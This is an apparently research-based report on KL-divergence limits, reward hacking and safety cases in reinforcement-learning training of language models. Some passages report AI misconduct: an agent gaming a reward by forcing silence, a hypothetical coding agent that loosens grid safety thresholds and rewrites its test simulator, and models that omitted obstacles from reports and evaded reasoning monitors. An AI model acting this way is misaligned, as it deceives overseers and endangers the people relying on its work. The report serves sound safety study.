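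A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by proxy reward and keeps a top share of them, measured by reference probability. It then samples from that share in proportion to those probabilities. If it keeps the top 37 per cent, each remaining response becomes 2.7 times as likely, and the KL divergence is 1 nat. A behaviour that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model then has at most a 2.7-in-a-million chance. The average of any measure of harm that is never negative can also rise by at most this factor, so developers don't have to know in advance which behaviours are harmful.

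The chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself, is a compromise between the two limits. For a single behaviour, a chi-squared limit implies

$$a \;\le\; q + \sqrt{\chi^2\, q(1-q)}$$

The table compares the three limits at two matched settings. Within each setting, any policy that meets the ratio cap also meets the chi-squared limit, and any that meets the chi-squared limit also meets the KL budget. The last column assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference model.

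| Limit | Highest rate for a one-in-a-million behaviour | Largest gain in proxy score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| Chi-squared of 1.72 | 0.13% | 1.16 |
| Ratio of 2.72 | 0.00027% | 1.02 |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 4.47 |
| Chi-squared of 22,025 | 15% | 4.21 |
| Ratio of 22,026 | 2.2% | 4.14 |

The ratio cap reduces the possible gain by 28 per cent at the tighter setting and by 7 per cent at the looser one. A quantilizer that keeps the top 19.5 per cent would match the full gain of 1.41 possible under the 1-nat budget, and would make no behaviour more than about 5.1 times as likely.

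A ratio cap restricts useful behaviour much more when that behaviour is rare in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A KL budget of 1 nat lets training raise that rate to about 16 per cent, while a ratio cap of 2.7 holds it below 3 in 10,000. The cap limits rare skills as tightly as rare faults, so it rules out much of what developers use reinforcement learning to achieve.

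A ratio cap also has to apply to the whole task rather than to each step. An agent that may double the probability of any action at each of 20 steps can make a sequence of actions about a million times as likely. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats must make some response at least $e^K$ times as likely. For a PPO policy at 20 nats, that factor is 485 million, so any cap the policy satisfied would be too loose to be useful.

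A KL penalty does imply a ratio cap if the reward has a fixed range. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows that no response at the optimum is more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, where $R$ is the width of the range. For $R = 1$, the cap is 22,026 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. If a controller adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target divergence, as in Ziegler's runs, the cap changes too.

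### When the reference model is an imitation

All these limits measure change from a reference model, which usually began by learning to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model and still do something that the people who wrote the text could be trusted never to do.

Suppose a group of bank clerks never sends unauthorized payments, and a model learns from a limited record of their work. The record doesn't rule out such payments, so the model gives them a probability of 0.5 per cent. Imitation training minimizes the KL divergence from the clerks to the model, which here is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the clerks, because it sometimes sends payments they never would. KL divergence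 doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the policy can diverge widely from the clerks even when the other two divergences are small.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. Consider a program that copies the clerks until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as an ordinary program that always copies the clerks, so past data can't lower its weight relative to the ordinary program's. If it is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the ordinary program's weight.

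A reinforcement learning agent can wait for the event and then behave like the second half of that program. By the argument in the proof, this costs at most

$$\Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = d + \ell(U) + \ell(E) + \ell(v\xi)$$

The terms $\ell(U)$ and $\ell(E)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the agent's objective and recognize the event. The third length is for a number used to set the program's target reward, and $d$ is a constant for the search code. The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, which makes the bound looser but still true. This total counts against the KL budget only once, however long the agent runs.

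More training data barely helps, because its only effect is that simple events gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem gives no figure for $\Delta$, which could be large. A $\Delta$ of 1,000 bits would use 693 nats, far more than any sensible budget for one response. But an agent working on one continuous task with a budget of 1 nat per response would have a total budget of 693 nats after 693 responses. No one can build the ideal imitator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of their negative results.

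They still prefer KL to some other measures. If the reference model gives a behaviour zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it does too. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures only how much probability moves, an optimized policy would move all of that probability to reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect reference model. They also say in their introduction that KL keeps bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference model, but the two-outcome bound supports that only for very small budgets.

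### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, used in its purely predictive form. The trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a small sentiment classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first tried a fixed penalty per token. The reward outweighed this penalty once the agent found a high-reward strategy, but a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning at all. They then designed a policy network that could not exceed a stated KL budget for the whole conversation.

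With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once both sides had fallen silent, the untrained model also predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to.

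GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the less optimized teacher |
|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10 nats | 84.7% |
| Untrained model against 20 nats | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% |

With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had a lower KL divergence per token than shorter ones. Yet empty turns were about as frequent in the longer conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. A reviewer who saw only the per-token figure would have judged the longer conversations safer. Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total KL divergence.

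They also argue that the silent teacher is further from real teachers than from the model. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a policy within 10 nats can always be silent only if the model is silent in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that silence is that common in the training data. But the 10-nat agent was not always silent, and a behaviour that appears in 76 per cent of conversations could have a reference rate as low as one in a million within the same budget. Nobody counted silent teachers in the data either, so this part of the argument remains a plausible guess.

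The experiment covers only a few runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent earned too little reward. Silence earned reward because of how the classifier scored empty text, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple. It does show that a small, one-time increase in KL divergence can redirect a whole conversation.

### An imitator that asks for help

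As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If three plausible models give an unauthorized payment probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 per cent, the reference model gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the reference model asks a person for help.

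If the correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy within $K$ nats of the imitator is therefore also within $K$ nats of the person, a guarantee that doesn't hold for imitators in general because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The drawback is that the imitator interrupts to ask for help, although under the theory the chance of this falls toward zero over time.

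No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. Several separately trained models could approximate the set of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

### From small changes in actions to large changes in outcomes

Agents also change the situations they face. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gives doses much like the reference policy's, except that they are a little low slightly more often. Over time, these doses move the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

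In a simplified version, the reference policy gives 1,000 doses, each equally likely to be standard or slightly low. The trained policy gives the low dose 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose, which would look negligible on a chart, but it adds up to 5 nats over the whole course. The patient gets about 550 low doses instead of about 500, a total that the reference policy would reach in fewer than one in a thousand courses of treatment.

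Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee against a loss of true reward. For a very broad family of divergences, including KL, and any scaling of the penalty, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalized proxy reward but earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show how often this happens in real tasks. Capping the total KL over a whole task does limit the change in the states visited, but only if the cap doesn't grow with the length of the task.

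Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between the trained and reference policies' occupancy measures, which cover the states visited as well as the actions. When the proxy and the true reward are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy and have correlation $r$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is the proxy minus $r$ times the true reward. This part has variance $1-r^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward. A later bound from Liu and colleagues gives the same condition. The condition can be too cautious, because for every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a better policy exists but no policy's proxy gain exceeds the limit.

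### What limits on visited states achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better, even for negative numbers. The gridworld is a toy environment in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the chatbot setting, a whole response counts as one action, so limits on actions and on visited states are the same.

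| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on states and actions visited | Chi-squared on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |
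| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Without a limit, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster. In the glucose setting, limiting visited states made nearly all the difference, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. Chi-squared clearly beat KL only in the gridworld. For the chatbot, its advantage over KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

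These results show each method at its best, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice does less harm. No formula gives the divergence between visited states in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. A reviewer would have to validate that network too.

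For ordinary chatbots, chi-squared limits already have a version that needs no separate reward model. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimization in 2024, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as a method similar to DPO with mainly theoretical support. The case for it is easiest to see in the optimum. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, setting the derivative to zero gives

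$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's weight now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 1$, overrating a response by 3 points adds at most 3 to its probability ratio, compared with a twentyfold increase in weight under a KL penalty. A good response that the reference model seldom gives gains just as slowly.

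### Can a fixed objective be safe for a very capable agent?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent capable enough to find the best possible policy for its proxy objective. The proxy scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants.

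Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's skill, since random changes to the code would probably do little harm.

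They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the true reward from a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, like an untrained network. It is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the true reward from skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, which they take to be much lower. A catastrophe is any average result below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

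$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The divergence is between two yes-or-no outcomes with those probabilities. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. The quantity $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. If most outcomes are out of reach, the proxy has to identify many acceptable ones for at least one to be achievable.

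If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits. A human choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons are far too few. But a reward model also starts from a network trained on a huge amount of human text, which contains information about what people want. With 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it can store up to 112 billion bits. We don't know how many of those bits concern the designer's wishes, so this example doesn't prove that the proxy must fail.

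In Marklund and colleagues' analysis, the amount of information a proxy needs depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If one in a million is acceptable, identifying one takes about 20 bits, however long its full description. Yet they estimate that the coding agent's proxy would need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one complete outcome might take terabytes and the proxy would need many such descriptions.

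The theorem's other conditions are also demanding:

| Condition | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The reward of one outcome gives no information about any other | Reward models generalize: a person who dislikes one blackout dislikes others |
| What the designer wants is unrelated to which outcomes are possible | People form many of their wishes around what they think is possible |
| The agent fully optimizes the proxy with knowledge of the environment | Training usually stops early, and developers then freeze the model |
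| The proxy stays fixed | Developers can collect new feedback and correct it |

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that $p$ stays tiny because similar outcomes should be about equally hard to reach, but this is doubtful for broad groups. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of grid readings but a very good chance of keeping the power on. If $p$ is close to 1 for some group, the requirement in the numerical example falls to about 2.3 bits. The theorem is therefore strongest for goals where small differences between outcomes matter a lot and the agent can't choose precisely among them.

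Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that a frozen model doesn't explicitly optimize an outcome-based objective while in use, and they leave the safety of such models to future work. This weakens the abstract's claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial development. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person.

A second theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns optimization limited by a penalty on the KL divergence from a set of harmless starting policies. They prove that, however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some penalty strength give a better average result than the starting policies, provided only that some of those policies have a chance of being better than others. In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise, and the optimization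 is very weak.

A developer can't conclude from this that a particular proxy has a safe and useful setting. The starting policies in the theorem also contain no information about the environment. Marklund and colleagues interpret KL limits and early stopping as ways to restrict what an agent learns about its environment, but a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of that information, and a limit measured from that model doesn't remove it.

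The proof does suggest a check for a real proxy. At the start of KL-penalized training, true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy under the reference model. So if people's ratings of the reference model's responses rise with the proxy score, a small amount of optimization should help, subject to sampling error. But the covariance doesn't indicate where the improvement ends. The proxy in the bank-fee example passes this check, yet true reward starts to fall after 0.03 nats.

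## Do current training runs still use a KL limit?

Some of the best-known open recipes for training reasoning models don't use a KL penalty. Their developers use verifiable rewards, which are computed by a program such as an answer checker or a test suite, and they found that training worked, or worked better, without the penalty. Other developers kept the penalty, and some of them also reset the reference model during training. Closed laboratories disclose far less about their training, and the safeguards that OpenAI has described since August 2026 are mostly reviews, monitoring and containment.

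### Why developers dropped the penalty

Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and, in its standard form, includes a KL penalty. *DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, starts from GRPO and removes the penalty. According to the paper, RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it near its starting point, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from that point, so the restriction "is not necessary".

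The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 mathematics problems. The model scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek's comparison model, trained from the same starting point, scored 47 per cent after twice as many steps. But this result is weak evidence about the KL penalty, because the paper traces the improvement from 30 per cent with plain GRPO to 50 per cent through five successive changes, and removing the penalty isn't one of them.

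Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tested the penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO with and without two kinds of KL term, one subtracted from the reward and one added to the loss. The version with neither had the most stable training and the best average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks. A second experiment, on a Llama model, also favoured training without the KL loss. These results are better grounds for dropping the penalty than DAPO's argument. However, benchmark accuracy is close to what the training rewarded, so the test would have missed most kinds of damage that a KL limit is meant to prevent.

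The KL penalty also requires extra memory and computation, because developers have to keep a second copy of the model and run it on every response. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, the copy takes up 64 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues mention the extra computation and the work of tuning another setting.

Without the KL penalty, not much else restrains the total drift. DAPO keeps PPO's clipping but raises the limit on how much a token's probability can grow per batch from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. Open-Reasoner-Zero's configuration also lists a clipping range, but the clipping never takes effect because each batch produces only one policy update, and the probabilities haven't changed yet when the algorithm calculates it. The learning rate and the number of steps (about 1,200 for the largest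 model) limit the drift instead.

### Who kept it

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) describes GRPO with its KL penalty as the dominant algorithm for verifiable rewards, and says that some recent work advocates dropping the penalty. The table lists six recipes. Its entries for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 rely on descriptions by Dymetman and by Hu and colleagues, not on the developers' own reports.

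| Recipe | KL term | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Penalty built into GRPO |
| Kimi k1.5 | Yes | Form and strength not given by Hu and colleagues |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Yes | Reference model reset during training |
| open-instruct | Yes | Fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the loss |
| *DAPO* | No | Clipping with a raised upper limit |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | No | One policy update per batch |

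These six recipes show that a validator can't assume a KL limit exists just because a model was trained with reinforcement learning. They are too few to show what most developers do, and most of them date from 2025.

Some researchers have also dropped the penalty when training against learned reward models. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the reward instead. They assume that the reward model's errors on a prompt add up to at most $\delta$. The policy then minimizes its worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy under errors within that limit. The gold score peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. They still measure KL divergence during training and use it to set $\delta$.

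Unlike a KL penalty, the theory behind this method doesn't account for how rare a response was in the reference model. In the bank-fee example, the reward model overrates C, the polished wrong answer, by 6 points and scores the other two correctly. A $\delta$ of 8 exceeds that error, yet the optimal policy still gives C 87.5 per cent of the time. As $\delta$ grows, the optimum moves toward giving every possible response the same probability, whereas a stricter KL penalty moves the policy back toward the reference model. A real run starts at the reference model and may never get near either optimum, but a validator shouldn't treat a larger $\delta$ as a substitute for a smaller KL budget.

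### How much drift does correct reasoning need?

DAPO's argument can be checked against the mathematics of 0/1 rewards. Suppose the reference model passes the checker with probability $p$. The bound for a single behaviour, with passing as the behaviour, then gives the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can pass with probability $\mu$. It never exceeds $-\ln p$, the cost of passing every time. Dymetman derives the penalty coefficient that leads to a given pass rate:

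$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The next table applies the bound and this formula to a target of 90 per cent.

| Reference model's pass rate | $\beta$ for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% (nats) | KL at 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | No reward needed | 0 | 0.11 |

Even if the reference model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it needs a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from that model, or 0.0007 nats per token over a 10,000-token response. So learning to answer correctly doesn't require much drift, as long as the reference model can occasionally produce correct answers.

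In practice, training incurs a larger KL penalty than the minimum needed for the same accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' runs, responses grew much longer during training, and from about step 680 the 7-billion-parameter model checked its own work more visibly. The penalty increases with every such change in style, whether or not the change makes the answer more likely to be right. The network may also be unable to represent the policy that would reach the same accuracy with the smallest penalty. DAPO's claim is therefore more convincing as a description of how these training methods behave than as a statement about what reasoning requires.

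Dymetman's formula also shows how little a typical KL coefficient restrains the pass rate. With a 0/1 reward, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a reference model that passes 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy fails about once in five million responses. A penalty that small may slow training, but training will still push the policy towards a perfect score.

### Choosing among perfect scores

The KL penalty can still affect which of the policies with a perfect score training produces. If a problem has a hundred acceptable solutions, a policy that always writes the same one and a policy that uses all hundred both get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor either.

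A KL penalty breaks the tie among policies that always pass by favoring the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches this policy, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the reference model with every failing response removed, so if the reference model writes one acceptable solution three times as often as another, the filtered model does too.

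Training on verifiable rewards often reduces the variety of a model's answers. Dymetman cites several studies in which a model became more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Some models did worse on the second measure than they had before training.

A small penalty may not prevent this. In a toy example by Dymetman, a response consists of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible responses pass. The policy's choice of each symbol depended only on the one before it, so it couldn't reproduce the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, it gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 combined, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gave 97 per cent to 000 alone.

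Dymetman attributes the collapse to a small $\beta$ combined with a policy that can't represent the filtered model. That can explain why the policy concentrated on three responses, but not why it then collapsed to one. A policy that chooses the first symbol with suitable probabilities and copies it twice always passes, and it is closer to the reference model than a policy that always writes 000. It therefore scores higher on the penalized objective at every $\beta$ above zero. The last step must come from the optimizer, which reached a nearby perfect score and stayed there. Dymetman also reports collapse at small $\beta$ in a version where the policy could represent the filtered model, which supports this explanation.

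A nonzero $\beta$ in the configuration file is weak evidence that a run preserved the variety of the model's responses. A reviewer can test this more directly by sampling many responses per prompt from both models and comparing how varied they are.

Training without a KL penalty could also damage abilities the model already had. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM Reasoning Enhancement* (2025) warns that without a KL term the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model, trained without the penalty, is a partial counterexample. It scored 84.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, up from 83.3 for its starting model. On the harder MMLU-Pro it scored 74.4, up from 55.1. So a run without a penalty doesn't have to damage general knowledge, but these two tests don't measure abilities such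 as following a bank's instructions or declining a request.

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero also started from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Staying close to a base model wouldn't make a customer-service assistant safe, so dropping the KL limit gives up less protection in these runs than it would if someone had already examined the reference model.

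### Does a checker remove the need for a limit?

A 0/1 reward can't have heavy-tailed errors, since it can't overrate a response by more than 1. Both teams also see simple rewards as a defence against reward hacking. The DAPO paper contrasts answer checking with reward models, which policies often exploit, and Hu and colleagues write that a minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking".

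Results in mathematics give this some support. Hu and colleagues removed every restraint on KL, and accuracy kept rising. Ackermann and colleagues used a language model as the judge in a mathematics task, and the policy lost nearly all its accuracy when trained without restraint. The two studies also used different models and methods, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

The checkers worked well partly because the researchers chose or rewrote problems to suit them. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their program couldn't evaluate them reliably. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. An answer of $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for instance, became the sum $a+b+c$. Even then, the checkers graded only the final answer, so a response could earn full reward with faulty reasoning.

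DAPO also describes a reward that wrongly penalized some sound reasoning. The system cut off and penalized responses that exceeded the maximum length. When the researchers excluded those responses from training, accuracy on AIME rose from 30 to 36 per cent. They later added a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 as a response goes from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. The final reward therefore depends on length as well as correctness, and a validator would have to review the length penalty too.

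Programs that test code leave more room for exploits than answer checkers do. The large gaps between visible and hidden test results in SpecBench are one sign of this, though they arose after training. The *SimHack* runs did involve training, but on problems with deliberate loopholes. Neither result shows how often ordinary training produces exploits or isolates the effect of a KL term.

The filtered model shows when a KL term could help. Suppose a flawed test suite accepts both honest solutions and an exploit, and compare two problems:

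| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions in the reference model | 30% | 0.001% |
| Exploits in the reference model | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Exploits in the filtered model | 1% | 99% |
| KL of the filtered model (nats) | 1.19 | 6.90 |
| KL of a policy that always exploits (nats) | 5.81 | 6.91 |

On the easier problem, the KL divergence of always exploiting is 4.6 nats higher than that of the filtered model, so a KL penalty favours honest work. Without the penalty, the two policies score equally. Training could then favour an exploit because it is easier to learn, for instance if one trick works on hundreds of problems that each need a different honest solution.

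On the harder problem, the exploit was already a hundred times as common as an honest solution, and the penalty preserves that ratio. No choice of $\beta$ makes honest solutions common, so the developers have to fix the test suite or remove the problem.

GRPO also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward on hard prompts. It divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.24 when one in 16 does. The reward therefore counts for about twice as much on the harder prompt, while $\beta$ stays the same. This makes the penalty weakest on some of the prompts where exploits are most likely to outnumber honest solutions.

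### What closed laboratories disclose

Anyone can measure how far Open-Reasoner-Zero drifted from the Qwen models it started from, because the weights of both are public. Outsiders can't do this for closed models. The DAPO paper complained in March 2025 that developers of leading reasoning models were concealing key details of their training. It named OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, although R1's weights are public.

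In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs had provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. These decisions limited optimization in practice, but OpenAI tied them to the state of its safeguards, not to a measured distance from a reference model.

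On 29 September, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training environments so that they don't reward hacks, adjust graders to penalize attempts at exploitation, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

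The newspaper's account includes no KL budget or other numerical limit on optimization, though a summary for general readers could easily omit one. It does mention blocking thresholds for how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. A validator could check such a threshold much as they would a KL budget, by asking for the number, the evidence behind it and the record of what happened when a run crossed it.

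OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated environments without live internet access, because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. The safety argument for sandboxes differs from the one for a KL limit, because sandboxes are meant to restrict what the policy can do even if it has learned something harmful.

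System cards, which laboratories publish to describe a model's tests and safeguards, are another source of evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's card for those models. On most alignment evaluations they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. These findings describe the finished models' behaviour, which matters more to a user than their KL divergence. But they don't show a validator how much optimization produced that behaviour, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been more honest.

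On 30 November, OpenAI also called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. KL divergence instead measures how much one model's predictions differ from another's. Two models with the same perplexity can respond to a customer very differently, so a cap based on perplexity would limit capability without limiting how far reinforcement learning had moved the policy.

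## What budget could a validator justify?

A validator could justify a KL budget as a way to protect average quality, for one reward model and one optimizer, if the developers have measured where true reward peaks and have tested beyond that point. In the hypothetical case here, the budget is 7.4 nats per response. It gives almost no protection against rare, severe harm, which needs a separate limit. The argument for this budget is original to this report and draws on the experiments, the bank guidance and the literature on safety cases. No regulator has adopted the argument, and SR 26-2 excludes generative models.

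### The statement to sign

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, tie a safety case to one operational context, and its claims can be narrower still. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, lists claims that safety holds only under stated constraints as a separate type, and a KL budget can support only a claim of that type. For a bank's customer-service assistant, the validator might sign this:

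> On this bank's customer questions, training with this reward model and this optimizer has moved the policy at most K nats per response from the original reference model. Within that distance, average true reward is higher than the reference model's and has not begun to fall. Each listed severe fault stays below its own limit.

Unlike the claim that a policy "stays close enough", this one can turn out to be false in ways that a reviewer can look for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Alongside the claims and the evidence, it records what each step depends on and the "defeaters" that could undo a claim. The same layout suits a KL budget:

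| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model is acceptable for this use | Tests on the bank's own customer questions | A serious fault that it already had before training |
| The KL figure is correct | Recalculation by someone outside the training team | The wrong estimator, or a reference model reset during training |
| Average true reward is still rising at K | A measured curve that extends past K | Fresh human ratings that peak earlier |
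| The proxy gain doesn't come from a few overrated responses | A fixed range for the reward, and a tail test | A gain that vanishes without the top 1 per cent of scores |
| Severe faults stay below their limits | Direct tests of the trained policy, and controls outside it | More faults in testing than the limit allows |

All five claims have to hold. A developer with excellent evidence for the third has shown that customers will be happier on average, but without evidence for the fifth, the developer has shown nothing about unauthorized payments.

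### The evidence to ask for

The developers should report KL per response, with its standard error and its spread across prompts. They should measure it from the original reference model, on prompts like those the bank's customers write. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) calls this measurement "far from straightforward". The validator can recalculate the figure from saved responses and the log-probabilities that both models assign to those responses. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 10 nats across responses, 2,500 responses give a standard error of 0.2 nats.

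A larger sample doesn't correct faulty training code. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that the error of incorrect implementations levelled off at a high value however many samples the researchers drew. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested small artificial sequence models and found that putting the k3 estimator in the reward gave the most biased gradient of the arrangements it compared. So the evidence has to include the code that applies the penalty.

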